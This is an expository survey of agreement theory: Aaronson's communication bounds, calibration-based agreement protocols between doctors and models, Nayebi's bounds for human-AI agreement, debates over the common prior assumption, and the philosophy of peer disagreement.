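In the conversation over states a, b, c and d, Bob's opening estimate is 1/3 at a, b and c, and 1 at d, so its average square is 1/3. After hearing it, Ann's estimate is 1/2 at a and b, 0 at c and 1 at d, which raises the average square to 3/8. Bob's next estimate matches hers at every state, so they agree and the average square stays at 3/8.

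Instead of announcing exact numbers, Ann and Bob can compare their estimates with that of an imagined third person who hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of her own. They both work out what her estimate would be, and each then says only whether their own is more than ε/4 above hers, more than ε/4 below it, or neither. This takes two bits per announcement, and the number of announcements is still of order 1/(δε²), so for a fixed δ, agreement takes on the order of 1/ε² bits. Agreement can take less communication than finding the correct value because the two estimates only have to be close to each other. If Ann and Bob each held n bits and had to find the value of a random function of all of them to within 1/10, they would have to exchange on the order of n bits.

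The result has two limitations. First, the probability 1 − δ comes from the shared prior. Ann and Bob can therefore expect to agree, but if their prior is badly wrong about the world, Aaronson's theorem gives no guarantee of how often they actually will. Second, they may agree for a while and then disagree again. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) therefore studies "lasting agreement", which Ann and Bob reach when no further conversation could change what they report.

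### When taking turns is slow

Aaronson also found cases in which taking turns needs almost 1/ε² announcements although another method needs only two. Ann has a list of random signs x₁, x₂, and so on, each +1 or −1, and Bob has a similar list y₁, y₂, and so on. The quantity they want to estimate is

1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Bob cannot use y₁ until he knows x₁, and Ann cannot use x₂ until she knows y₁. Each announcement settles one term and opens up the next, so they usually stay about 2ε apart until they have gone through both lists.

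In what Aaronson calls the attenuated protocol, Ann and Bob each send a single message with the first few signs on their list. They replace some signs with coin flips, increasingly often further down the list. Each term then affects Ann's estimate slightly differently from Bob's, and these small differences mostly cancel out. If they sent exact signs and then stopped, the last term would leave their estimates 2ε apart. The length of the two messages depends on δ but not on ε.

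The bound also extends to larger groups. If N people can talk only to their neighbours in a network, and a message from any person can reach any other in at most D steps, about ND²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What a listener has to know about the speaker

To learn anything from Ann's announcement, Bob has to work out in which states she would have made it. For every state he has not ruled out, he needs to know which cell of her partition she would be in, how probable she would consider the states in that cell, and how she would turn those probabilities into an announcement. From the second round on, he also needs to know how his earlier announcements would have narrowed her cell in each of these states, which depends on what she knows about his partition.

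The agents need not know one another's evidence, but they must know the information structure, the prior and one another's reasoning. Aaronson says that messages would be useless to people who did not know each other's partitions. Like Aumann, he defends the assumption that people know these partitions by including everyone's mental state in the description of each state of the world.

He also mentions a difficulty he cannot resolve. If Ann's and Bob's brains store n bits each, they would seem to need larger brains to consider every possible state of both. He suggests that only a small part of each brain is relevant to any one topic. He also expects uncertainty to shrink at higher levels of opinions about opinions, because there are few ways to form an opinion about someone's opinion of one's own opinions.

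### Imitating perfect Bayesians

Even when the conversation is short, each announcement may take far too much computation, since n yes-or-no facts produce 2ⁿ states. Aaronson therefore studied people with limited computing power. He assumes they can calculate the quantity at any given state and pick random states from those that either person would consider possible given any evidence. Ann can then estimate the quantity by averaging over a sample. She can estimate what Bob would have said at one of the sampled states by taking another sample from his point of view.

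Sampling leads to small errors, which can matter a great deal if Ann's true estimate is almost exactly on the boundary between two messages. Aaronson solves this by having both people add a little random noise to every number they announce. They still agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, and the noise hides the sampling errors. Even a referee with unlimited computing power who saw all the evidence and the whole transcript would have almost no chance of telling whether Ann and Bob were perfect Bayesians or only imitating them.

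The amount of computation does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). This quantity is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, and Aaronson accepts that the method is impractical. The method also requires Ann to sample from Bob's point of view, so she must know as much about his information structure as before.

### Calibration in place of a theory of the other mind

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, drop this requirement and the shared prior. They consider a person and a machine-learning model that make predictions together each day. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic model might estimate the probability that each day's patient has an infection. The model has data from many more patients, but the doctor can see how this patient reacts to touch. The model predicts in odd rounds and the doctor in even ones. Each day's conversation ends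 once two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient has the infection and 0 if not.

Ordinary calibration would mean that among the days on which the model says 70%, about 70% of the patients have the infection. Collina and colleagues require something stronger, which they call conversation calibration. Take any odd round k and any two numbers v and v′. Look at all the days on which the conversation reached round k, the doctor had just said v′ and the model answered v. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every such choice,

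sum of (v − y) over those days = 0.

In other words, the average outcome on those days is v. The condition for the doctor is the same, with even rounds.

The definition uses only two announced numbers and the outcome, so it applies whatever the doctor's prior, evidence or method of reasoning. It also requires less than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given everything said so far, while conversation calibration requires this only given the latest prediction and the one before it. A separate record for every possible number would have too few cases, so the full definition groups the other party's predictions into narrow intervals and allows a small error.

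Such a record would settle some of the disagreements Lederman describes. Clarisse, who cannot tell similar rectangles apart, always gives probability 1/2 to the rectangle being extreme, while Walter always gives 5/8. If the experimenters rolled their fair die every day, they would show her an extreme rectangle on about five days out of eight. Clarisse could see from this record that 1/2 was too low, without finding out what was wrong with her evidence. More generally, if two people each announce the same probability every time, and their probabilities differ, at most one of them can be calibrated.

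The pair who each wrongly believed the other had tossed the coin only once could also benefit. Suppose Bob opens with "1/3", and Ann, who has seen HHHT, answers "4/7" (about 57.1%). Over many such days, heads would follow about 55.2% of the time. This matches the 16/29 she would have calculated had she known that Bob sometimes tosses the coin four times. She could therefore correct her answer without ever learning how many times Bob tosses it.

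### One exchange, step by step

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose that both the doctor and the model are conversation-calibrated.

1. The model looks at the patient's data and says 0.7.
2. The doctor examines the patient and says 0.4. Because she is conversation-calibrated, 40% of patients have the infection on days when the model opens with 0.7 and she answers 0.4.
3. On those days, the average squared error of the model's prediction is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33. The doctor's is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The difference is 0.09, which is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4.
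4. The gap is larger than 0.1, so the conversation continues. The model now consults its record of earlier days on which the doctor gave about the same answer in round 2 and the conversation continued. About 40% of those patients had the infection, so the model says about 0.4 and they agree.
5. Both learn whether this patient has the infection and add the result to their records.

Step 4 follows the simplest method that Collina and colleagues give for turning any model into one that can take part in such conversations. The original model makes only the first prediction. After that, a separate forecasting algorithm handles each combination of a round and an interval containing the doctor's last prediction. The algorithm keeps track of whether each number it could predict has been too high or too low so far. It then finds two neighbouring numbers, where the lower has not been too high and the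 upper has not been too low, and announces either one.

Over T days, the algorithm's predictions differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by at most 2√T + 1 in total, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. For 10,000 days, this is an average of about 0.02 per day. But the method doesn't use the patient's data after the first round, so a model facing a calibrated doctor would learn to repeat what she says.

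### How long agreement takes

Collina and colleagues' proof resembles Aaronson's, with squared error in place of the average squared estimate. At each round, either most of the remaining conversations end, leaving few, or many continue. On the days when they continue, the latest predictions differ from the previous ones by at least ε, and because they are calibrated, their squared error is lower by at least ε² on average. The average error lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall this way only a limited number of times. If the run is long enough, the parties agree within about 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of the days. Their predictions are then more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

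| What the parties agree on | What calibration requires | Rounds needed on all but a share δ of days |
|---|---|---|
| One number | The average outcome matches the prediction, given the other party's last prediction | 1/(ε²δ) |
| d numbers | The same, separately for each of the d numbers | d/(ε²δ) |
| An action | Predictions are right on average, given the action each party recommends | 1/(εδ) |
| One number, among n parties | One party meets the condition with each of the others, and they meet it with that party | 2n/(ε²δ) |

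To agree on actions, the parties announce only what they would do, such as which treatment to give. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own. The proof tracks the usefulness of the recommended actions, which rises by ε rather than ε² each time the conversation continues. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit falls from about 1,000 rounds to about 100, and it doesn't depend on how many numbers describe the outcome. With n parties, the total number of rounds grows in proportion to n, because each party must wait for the others to speak.

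The number of days needed is a more serious problem. For one number, Collina and colleagues' guarantee with their forecasting algorithm requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, which is a billion if ε and δ are both 0.1. A doctor could not see that many patients in a lifetime, although this is the worst case and actual conversations may become reliable much sooner. For actions, the number of days grows only with 1/(ε²δ²), but it also increases steeply with the number of possible actions.

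Agreement also requires both parties to be calibrated. The model can ensure its own calibration whatever the doctor does, but it can't make her change her mind. If she gives every patient a 0.9 probability of infection and only 30% have it, the model will learn to predict about 0.3, which is right on average, but the two will never agree.

### Correcting distorted reports

A record can also help when someone announces a number that doesn't match what they think. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study speakers who consistently overstate or understate their confidence, or who move towards what the previous speaker said.

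In a small version of their model, Ann and Bob each privately toss a fair coin. If Ann gets heads, the probability of the event is 0.85 if Bob also gets heads and 0.55 if he gets tails. She therefore announces 0.7, and Bob can infer that her coin landed heads. He also has heads, so he should say 0.85, but he always reports a number halfway between his true opinion and 1/2, so he says 0.675. If Ann assumes that he meant either 0.85 or 0.55, she will choose 0.55, because it is closer to 0.675, and wrongly conclude that his coin landed tails. But if she has a record of days on which she said 0.7 and he answered 0.675, she can see that the event happened on 85% of them.

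Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this kind of correction recovers the speaker's true posterior. The result requires that, after any given announcement, different opinions always lead to different reports. The correction must account for the previous announcement, because a speaker who gives in to others will say different things depending on what was announced before. In the team's tests with language models that solve mazes together, such corrections improved the results of all four models.

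In a later paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), Collina, Goel, Gupta, Roth, Ira Globus-Harris and Mirah Shi give conditions under which the agreed prediction also makes good use of both parties' evidence. These conditions do not depend on any assumption about how the data arise.

### Agreement between people and AI without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about agreement without a common prior. He treats getting AI systems to act as people want as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, have M tasks. For each task, they estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on which of up to D states is true. They succeed if, with high probability, their estimates are within ε of each other on every task.

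His agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Each may start from a different prior, but they know one another's information partitions, which Nayebi justifies in the same way as Aumann and Aaronson do. He proves that they will agree after a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one task and two agents, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's bound has no term like D, which appears here because the agents no longer share a prior and, in Nayebi's proof, have to find a common one. D can be very large, because a task that involves 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. The second term is 78,125 times as large for ten agents as for two.

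These figures are upper limits, so a faster method may exist. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that no method can speed up agreement when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. Aaronson gives an example that suggests why more tasks require more communication. Ann and Bob each hold a random number and must estimate the average of the two. To agree within ε, each has to send on the order of log(1/ε) bits, since neither can guess the other's number. If they have many unrelated tasks like this one, what they say about the first will not help with the rest. Nayebi finds further exponential slowdowns for agents with limited computing power who exchange noisy messages.

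Nayebi's result is compatible with that of Collina and colleagues because the two make different assumptions. Nayebi's agents learn only from one another, while the doctor and the model also find out every day who was right. These outcomes take the place of the common prior by giving both parties the same standard to correct themselves against. The doctor and the model also have to agree on much less. If they had to agree on the probability of each of D states, d would equal D and the limit on the number of rounds would grow in proportion to D, as it does in Nayebi's result. Using actions would keep the number of rounds small, but the doctor and the model would need more days to become calibrated.

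Many of the questions that matter in Nayebi's setting may never have an outcome that shows who was right. For example, two people who disagree about what an AI system ought to value may have nothing like a patient's test result to wait for, and conversation calibration is then of no use to them.

### Averages and particular days

Calibration describes a whole run of predictions, so it can hide large errors within that run. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance every day for 1,000 days, and the event happens on each of the first 700 days and never again. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole run, although every prediction in the last 300 days is badly wrong.

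The forecasting algorithm that Collina and colleagues use keeps its overall guarantee even if the outcomes change completely, because it continues to learn from them. A correction based on old transcripts lacks this guarantee and can fail when circumstances change. In the example with the two coins, Ann might learn to double the distance between Bob's announcements and 1/2. If Bob then starts to report his opinions accurately, she will treat his 0.85 as certainty.

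Calibration also gives every day the same weight. Someone who misreports on ten days out of 100,000 will hardly affect the record, even if those are the days with the most at stake. Collina and colleagues assume that both parties act in good faith, which a good record alone cannot establish. Their guarantee also excludes a share δ of the days without identifying them, so a doctor who has disagreed with the model for a long time cannot tell whether today is one of the exceptions.

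The hardest case for this approach is a question that arises only once. Even for a single conversation, though, Collina and colleagues prove that two Bayesians who share a correct prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, agree within ε about d numbers after at most 3d/(ε²δ) messages. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) relies on a bound of the same form, with the number of available actions in place of d. To prove their bound, Collina and colleagues imagine the same two people having many independent conversations about cases drawn from their prior. Most of these conversations must be short, and since the first is no different from the rest, it is probably short too.

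But this argument relies on the assumptions that the record was supposed to replace. Both people need the correct prior, and each has to know how the other arrives at their announcements. Two physicists who disagree about whether spacetime is supersymmetric have no record of earlier cases to consult. They could compare their past predictions about other questions in physics, but they would have to decide how similar those questions are to this one, and they may disagree about that too if they start from different priors.

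## Whether a common prior means anything among agents who cannot inspect one another

If the two physicists started from different priors, Aumann's theorem gives them no reason to expect agreement. So it matters whether rational people can have different priors, and whether people who cannot look into each other's minds could ever find out that theirs differ.

### Harsanyi's doctrine

John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs, so two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann treats this claim, the Harsanyi doctrine, as equivalent to the assumption of a common prior. He also thinks that attempts to reconcile people's probabilities presuppose the doctrine, because such attempts make sense if people are in effect exchanging information but not if their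 priors differ innately.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that utilities, the values people place on outcomes, are personal but rarely accept the same about probabilities. Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. According to Ziv Hellman, economists often answer that a model with different priors could produce virtually any outcome. This is a reason to assume common priors in a model, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

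Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's common-prior doctrine long before Morris argued that open disagreement refutes common priors. He did not find this evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic biases. For example, the psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

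### Gul's objection

In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether a common prior is always meaningful, an objection that doesn't depend on how often people disagree. His *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, reprinted in 2023, distinguishes two readings of the states in a model. On the first, they are only a notation for people's belief hierarchies, that is, what they now believe about the world and about each other. Two card players had the same information before the deal, but two doctors who meet over a patient never went through such a prior stage, because there was no time when both lacked all evidence about medicine and about each other. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, quote an earlier draft in which Gul calls the prior stage "meaningless" in such cases.

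On the second reading, the prior is an opinion that people really held. Gul considers this reading un-Bayesian and finds it problematic that people would then have probabilities for their own actions. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, gives a game that shows the difficulty. Ann and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, and their common prior gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the one where both defect. If Ann cooperates, she should think Bob is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but if she defects, she should be certain that he cooperates. This would make sense if a mediator had picked one of the three outcomes at random and told each player only their own part. Without a mediator, Ann's decision changes her opinion of what Bob will do, although she has learned nothing about him. Guarino and Tsakas (2021) regard this as clearly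 at odds with the usual Bayesian view that beliefs change only when new information arrives.

In his reply to Gul, which Lederman quotes, Aumann maintained that the common prior assumption expresses Harsanyi's doctrine. Hédoin finds this defence "purely formal" and thinks it is hard to give the assumption any substantive meaning. But other economists had found a way to define a common prior entirely in terms of people's current beliefs.

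### A test by betting

Suppose Ann owns an asset that is worth either $1 or $2. Ann assigns a probability of 2/3 to its being worth $1, and Bob assigns 1/3. Neither has private evidence, and both opinions are common knowledge. Ann values the asset at about $1.33 and Bob at about $1.67, so if she sells it to him for $1.50, each expects to gain about 17 cents. With a common prior, they could not have common knowledge that both expect to gain, because whatever one gains the other loses.

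Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Samet proved that the converse also holds, so in finite models people's posteriors could have come from a common prior exactly when no bet is commonly known to favour every party. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) credit Samet with showing that Morris's and Feinberg's proofs rest on the same geometric fact.

1. Take Ann's posteriors, one for each of her cells in M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Any weighted average of them is a prior from which she could have derived them, because the weights simply state how probable each cell was.
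2. Ann's possible priors therefore form a convex set, which means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Bob's form another.
3. If the two sets share a point, it is a common prior. A bet that favours Ann in all her cells has a positive expected value for her under this prior and a negative one for Bob, so it cannot favour him in all of his.
4. If the sets share no point, a flat surface separates them. It defines a payment for each state such that Ann expects to gain in all her cells, and Bob expects to gain in all of his by taking the other side.

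The bet may have to depend on people's opinions as well as on the facts. In an example from Gul, Ann knows whether it is raining and Bob does not. Bob gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann considers these two opinions equally likely whether or not it is raining. All this is common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring find a bet that suits both Ann and Bob. With the stakes scaled up, it amounts to Ann selling Bob the following ticket.

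| Weather | Bob's probability of rain | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | $0 |
| Rain | 0.5 | $22 |
| Dry | 0.4 | $20 |
| Dry | 0.5 | $2 |

Ann values the ticket at $11 whether or not it is raining. Bob values it at $12 whichever opinion he holds, since 0.6 × $20 and 0.5 × $22 + 0.5 × $2 both equal $12. If Ann sells Bob the ticket for $11.50, both always expect to gain, so they cannot have a common prior. Aumann's theorem cannot be used to show this, because there is no uncertain event for which both posteriors are common knowledge.

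Bonanno and Nehring answer Gul by defining a common prior as the absence of such publicly known disagreements, a definition that does not refer to the past. Hellman and Pintér go further, arguing that people's actual starting points do not matter. In their example there are five states. One person learns whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5}, and the other learns whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5}. If both start with a uniform prior, the first ends up assigning 1/3 to each state in {1,2,3} or 1/2 to each state in {4,5}. She would have the same posteriors if her prior had given 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/4 to each of the other two, so nothing she now believes or does depends on which prior she had.

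### Three people and false beliefs

This answer to Gul works less well for larger groups. Suppose a coin lies under cup a, b or c. Ann sees whether it is under c, and if it isn't, she thinks b is twice as likely as a. Bob sees whether it is under a, and if it isn't, he thinks c is twice as likely as b. Carol sees whether it is under b, and if it isn't, she thinks a is twice as likely as c. Any two of them could have a common prior. Ann and Bob's, for example, could give a, b and c weights of 1, 2 and 4. But all three could not share a prior, because no three positive numbers are each double the next in a circle. All three would therefore want to take the following bet, although no two of them could find a bet that both would want to take.

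| Coin under | Ann gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −$4 | $1 | $3 |
| b | $3 | −$4 | $1 |
| c | $1 | $3 | −$4 |

If Ann learns that the coin is not under c, she expects to gain (−4 + 2 × 3)/3 dollars, or about 67 cents. If it is under c, she gains a dollar. The same holds for Bob and Carol with their own cups. But each is assessing a different quantity, so they do not disagree about any single number. Bonanno and Nehring doubt that one can make sense of this condition without imagining an earlier stage.

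False beliefs cause another problem. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, a game theorist knows how to spell Harsanyi's name, but a second person believes that the spelling is "Harsaniy" and that this is common belief between them. There is no bet that they commonly believe to favour both, so they pass the test, but their "common prior" gives the true situation probability zero. Bonanno and Nehring can exclude such cases only by adding that nobody has false beliefs and that this is common belief. People cannot establish this just by comparing their opinions.

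### What people could check

If Ann and Bob cannot inspect each other's minds, they may be unable to settle the bet about rain, because the payment depends on what Bob thought. He could write down his probability and seal it in an envelope before he learns about the weather. He has a reason to be honest here, since a false answer would lower the ticket's value to him from $12 to $10, but other bets may reward lying.

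Even an accepted bet does not prove that two people have different probabilities. As Robin Hanson notes in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, rescaling a person's probabilities and utilities together changes none of her decisions. Suppose Ann and Bob both give rain a probability of 1/2, but Ann's roof leaks, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains. She will offer to pay Bob $1.50 if it stays dry in return for $1 if it rains, and Bob will accept. An observer who does not know about the roof might conclude that Ann thinks rain is more likely than Bob does.

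The betting test also fails to detect the kind of common prior that Lederman has in mind. Leo and Ulrich share a prior, but it is not common knowledge which prior it is. Their posteriors, 2/3 for Leo and 1/2 for Ulrich, are common knowledge. If Leo gives Ulrich 58 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs, each expects to gain about 8 cents. They therefore fail the test, yet at every state they have the same prior and would have the same probabilities given the same evidence, as Harsanyi's doctrine requires.

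The greatest obstacle is that the test depends on the whole belief hierarchy. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) showed that in finite models, a common prior restricts the first N levels of people's beliefs about each other's beliefs only by requiring that the two people's priors have the same support, which means that they give positive probability to the same states. For example, Ann cannot be certain both that the asset is worth $1 and that Bob gives that value zero probability. If the supports match, there is always a model with a common prior in which the first N levels are exactly the same.

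For Ann's asset, his construction with N = 2 amounts to drawing one of eight cards at random. The asset is worth $1 if the card is L1, L2, L3 or L4, and $2 if it is H1, H2, H3 or H4. Ann and Bob each learn only which of their own three groups contains the card.

| Ann's groups | Her value | Bob's groups | His value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, H1 | 4/3 | L1, H1, H2 | 5/3 |
| L3, L4, H2 | 4/3 | L2, H3, H4 | 5/3 |
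| H3, H4 | 2 | L3, L4 | 1 |

If the card is L1, Ann and Bob value the asset as they did with different priors, and each knows the other's value. But Ann cannot rule out L2. If the card were L2, Bob could not rule out H3, where Ann would value the asset at $2, so Ann does not know that Bob knows her value. A deck of sixteen cards adds another level, and a deck of 2ᴺ⁺¹ cards reproduces the first N levels.

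The two situations look alike until Ann and Bob try to trade. With the cards, Bob learns from Ann's offer to sell for $1.50 that the card is not H3 or H4. If it were L2, he would now know that the asset is worth only $1 and would refuse. So when he is willing to buy, Ann knows the card is L1 or H1. She now values the asset at exactly $1.50 and has nothing to gain from the sale. With different priors, they would have learned nothing from the offers and would have traded. Some common prior always comes close, but the behaviour can be completely different, so Lipman warns against concluding that different priors are unimportant.

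A larger deck could delay this change for any length of time, so no fixed number of announcements can prove that Ann and Bob have different priors, but a long standoff can be strong evidence that they do. By Aaronson's argument about squared estimates, if two people with a common prior keep announcing their probabilities, the chance that these still differ by 1/3 after 900 announcements is at most 1%. This figure assumes that both people are honest and update correctly, so a standoff could also mean that one of them is dishonest or updates incorrectly. For infinite models, Lipman needs an extra condition, and *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes cases in which people could not have agreed on a trade before they received their information but do agree on one afterwards.

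### Where priors come from

Hanson's main argument for common priors, in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), does not depend on betting. He asks what a rational person should think about the origin of her own prior, and argues that some origins are better than others. For example, if she found out that someone had put a probe into her brain a few minutes ago and changed her prior at random, she would probably want to change it back.

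Standard models cannot address this question because each person's prior is the same in every state. Hanson therefore adds an earlier model, in which people do not yet know which priors they will receive. Each person has a pre-prior, which gives probabilities to every combination of ordinary facts and assigned priors. He requires that her pre-prior, conditional on who received which prior, give every ordinary event the same probability as the prior she received.

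Suppose Ann could receive a prior that gives rain a probability of 0.7 while Bob receives one that gives it 0.3, or the reverse. Hanson's condition requires her pre-prior to give rain 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Before receiving any prior, she must therefore think that her own will be informative about the weather and that Bob's will add nothing. But if she thinks both priors come from the same process, such as ordinary genetic inheritance, she has no reason to treat the two cases differently. The same applies to Bob. So if both satisfy Hanson's condition, either they have a common prior or each believes that their own prior had a special origin.

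This argument suits people who cannot inspect each other's minds, since Ann can learn about genes and upbringing without knowing anything about Bob's hierarchy of beliefs. It is most persuasive against someone who accepts that she and her opponent formed their views in much the same way. But Gul's objection applies to it even more strongly, because Hanson's pre-priors describe people who know nothing at all, including which prior they will have, and nobody has ever been in that position. Ann could also reject Hanson's condition if she sees no reason why her present opinions should match those of an imaginary person without a prior.

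### Shared evidence and shared words

A less demanding defence of common priors is that people who start with different opinions will end up with similar ones after enough shared experience. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) show in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that this convergence can fail when people are unsure how the signals they observe relate to the truth.

Suppose a laboratory tests the same blood sample repeatedly, and in the long run 60% of the results are positive. Ann and Bob both start with a probability of 1/2 that the sample is infected. They know that the test is either right 60% of the time or, if someone mixed up the labels, wrong 60% of the time. The results fit an infected sample with the right labels and a healthy sample with the wrong ones equally well. Ann gave the labels a 0.9 probability of being right, so she ends up 90% sure of an infection.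 Bob gave them only 0.2, so he ends up 20% sure. They agreed about the infection at first, but seeing the same results led them to disagree. Further results cannot resolve the disagreement, because they will only confirm the 60% rate.

Ann and Bob could soon find out whether the labels are right by testing a sample they already know to be infected. Without a record that includes such outcomes, they will agree only if they already had similar opinions about the labels. Harsanyi's defenders can still say that Ann and Bob should have started with the same opinion, but they can no longer rely on experience to produce it.

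Some apparent disagreements are only about words. Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets showed that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret the same sentence differently. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be any whole number from 16 to 25 degrees. Ann calls 19 degrees or more "warm", and Bob calls 23 or more "warm". Ann gives "it will be warm" a probability of 0.7, and Bob gives it 0.3. They might agree to bet on it. But once they write down the temperature at which Ann wins, they will find that they assign the same probability to her winning, and neither will see any advantage in the bet.

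### What each side would have to show

Defenders of Harsanyi's doctrine need to explain what is irrational about two people who fail the betting test. Hellman and Pintér justify their definition of a single person's prior by pointing out that anyone whose prior does not fit her posteriors will accept a trade that she is sure to regret once she has her evidence. With two people who have different priors, only the pair is sure to lose. An outsider could buy the asset from Ann for $1.40 and sell it to Bob for $1.60, making 20 cents from them whatever it turns out to be worth, but Ann and Bob would each still think they had made a good trade. Defenders must therefore explain why either of them should care about their joint loss, or show, as Hanson tries to, that each has a reason of their own to doubt their prior.

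Critics who cite public disagreements as evidence against common priors would have to find two people who agree on how to settle a bet and who value money equally whatever happens. They would also have to show that neither person has made a mistake or suspects the other of making one. Even then, the two might share a prior without knowing which one it is, like Leo and Ulrich. All of these explanations are very hard to rule out when people cannot examine each other's reasoning, so disagreements among scientists and jurors are much weaker evidence against common priors than Morris's argument suggests.

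## Whether peers can share all their evidence

Economists usually trace open disagreement to private evidence or different priors, while philosophers who study disagreement mostly begin with two people who have no private evidence. In 1976, the year of Aumann's theorem, Keith Lehrer claimed that people cannot rationally disagree if they share all their information and have even minimal respect for each other's judgement (Kelly 2006, *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*).

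In this idealised case, epistemic peers have the same evidence and arguments and are equally good at assessing them. The usual examples also assume that each has good reason to believe this about the other. Aumann's theorem, by contrast, allows Ann and Bob to have private evidence. If they had the same evidence, they could disagree only if they had different priors or one of them had made a mistake, so peers' reasoning is what remains hidden from each other.

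The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes two senses in which peers can be equally good. Likelihood peers are equally likely to judge a question correctly, while conditional peers are equally likely to be right if they disagree. Ann may think Bob is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, but be so confident of the answer that, if he denied it, she would be 95% sure that he was wrong. Bob is then her likelihood peer but not her conditional peer. Two students who have compared their maths homework for years may find that, when their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong 20% of the time. They know from this record that they are peers in both senses.

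### Equal weight and total evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two people with equally good eyesight at the finish line of a very close race. One sees horse A win and the other sees horse B win. Most people think both should now suspend judgement. The same seems true of two people whose equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, since neither has reason to favour her own thermometer just because it is hers.

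The equal weight view extends this verdict to peers in general. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) holds that anyone who counts an adviser as a peer should give the adviser's conclusion the same weight as her own. He argues that otherwise Ann could assume in each disagreement with Bob that he had probably made the mistake, and conclude that she was the better judge. Richard Feldman defended suspending judgement when peers disagree in his early papers. David Christensen was sympathetic to splitting the difference, which means that if Ann gives a claim probability 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, both should move to 0.5.

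Kelly rejects this because it ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence Ann and Bob share supports 0.2, so Bob assessed it correctly. On Kelly's total evidence view, they should weigh their two opinions as further evidence alongside the original evidence. One opinion supports the claim and the other opposes it, but the original evidence still counts against the claim, so both should end up below 0.5. Chen and Worsnip explain in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that Kelly treats a peer's opinion as higher-order evidence, which bears on the claim by bearing on what the rest of the evidence supports or on how well someone has assessed it.

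Kelly also describes a case in which neither person may need to change their confidence. Ann's confidence in a claim is 0.7 and Bob's is slightly lower, on the same evidence, and each has always thought the other's figure as reasonable as their own. It is hard to see why they should have to change their figures when they meet. Kelly suggests that defenders of equal weight should appeal to the Uniqueness Thesis, which Lederman wanted to protect, and reply that the two figures cannot both be rational. Kelly finds the thesis less plausible the more finely one measures confidence, yet the equal weight view needs fine measurements, because without them an atheist and an agnostic would have no halfway point to move to.

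Both views depend on the evidence being shared, and on people knowing that it is. The argument for equal weight relies on symmetry, which fails if Ann knows that she has seen an important document and Bob has not. The total evidence view compares both opinions with what a single body of evidence supports. If Ann and Bob have different evidence, 0.8 may be right for her and 0.2 for him, so neither has necessarily made a mistake.

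### Evidence that people cannot pass on

In *Disagreement*, a collection of essays, Feldman and Warfield (2010) concede that real people rarely if ever have exactly the same evidence. In one of the essays, Peter van Inwagen describes his long disagreement with David Lewis about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Lewis thought it was, and van Inwagen thinks it is not. They talked and corresponded at length, and van Inwagen is certain that Lewis understood every argument van Inwagen knew of. He is unwilling to call either of them irrational. But if their evidence allowed Lewis to be a compatibilist, it did not support incompatibilism, and van Inwagen had no basis for his own view.

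Van Inwagen might explain his disagreement with Lewis by supposing that he had evidence Lewis lacked, an insight he could not put into words. For example, he sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and cannot say how he knows. Mathematicians are often sure of a theorem long before they can prove it. Perhaps some accident of van Inwagen's brain lets him see a connection between two propositions that Lewis, who was just as able, could not.

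Van Inwagen finds this tempting but hard to believe. He holds many philosophical views that other able philosophers reject, so he would need a separate lucky accident for each, or one that made him better at philosophy in general. He admits he has no satisfactory answer.

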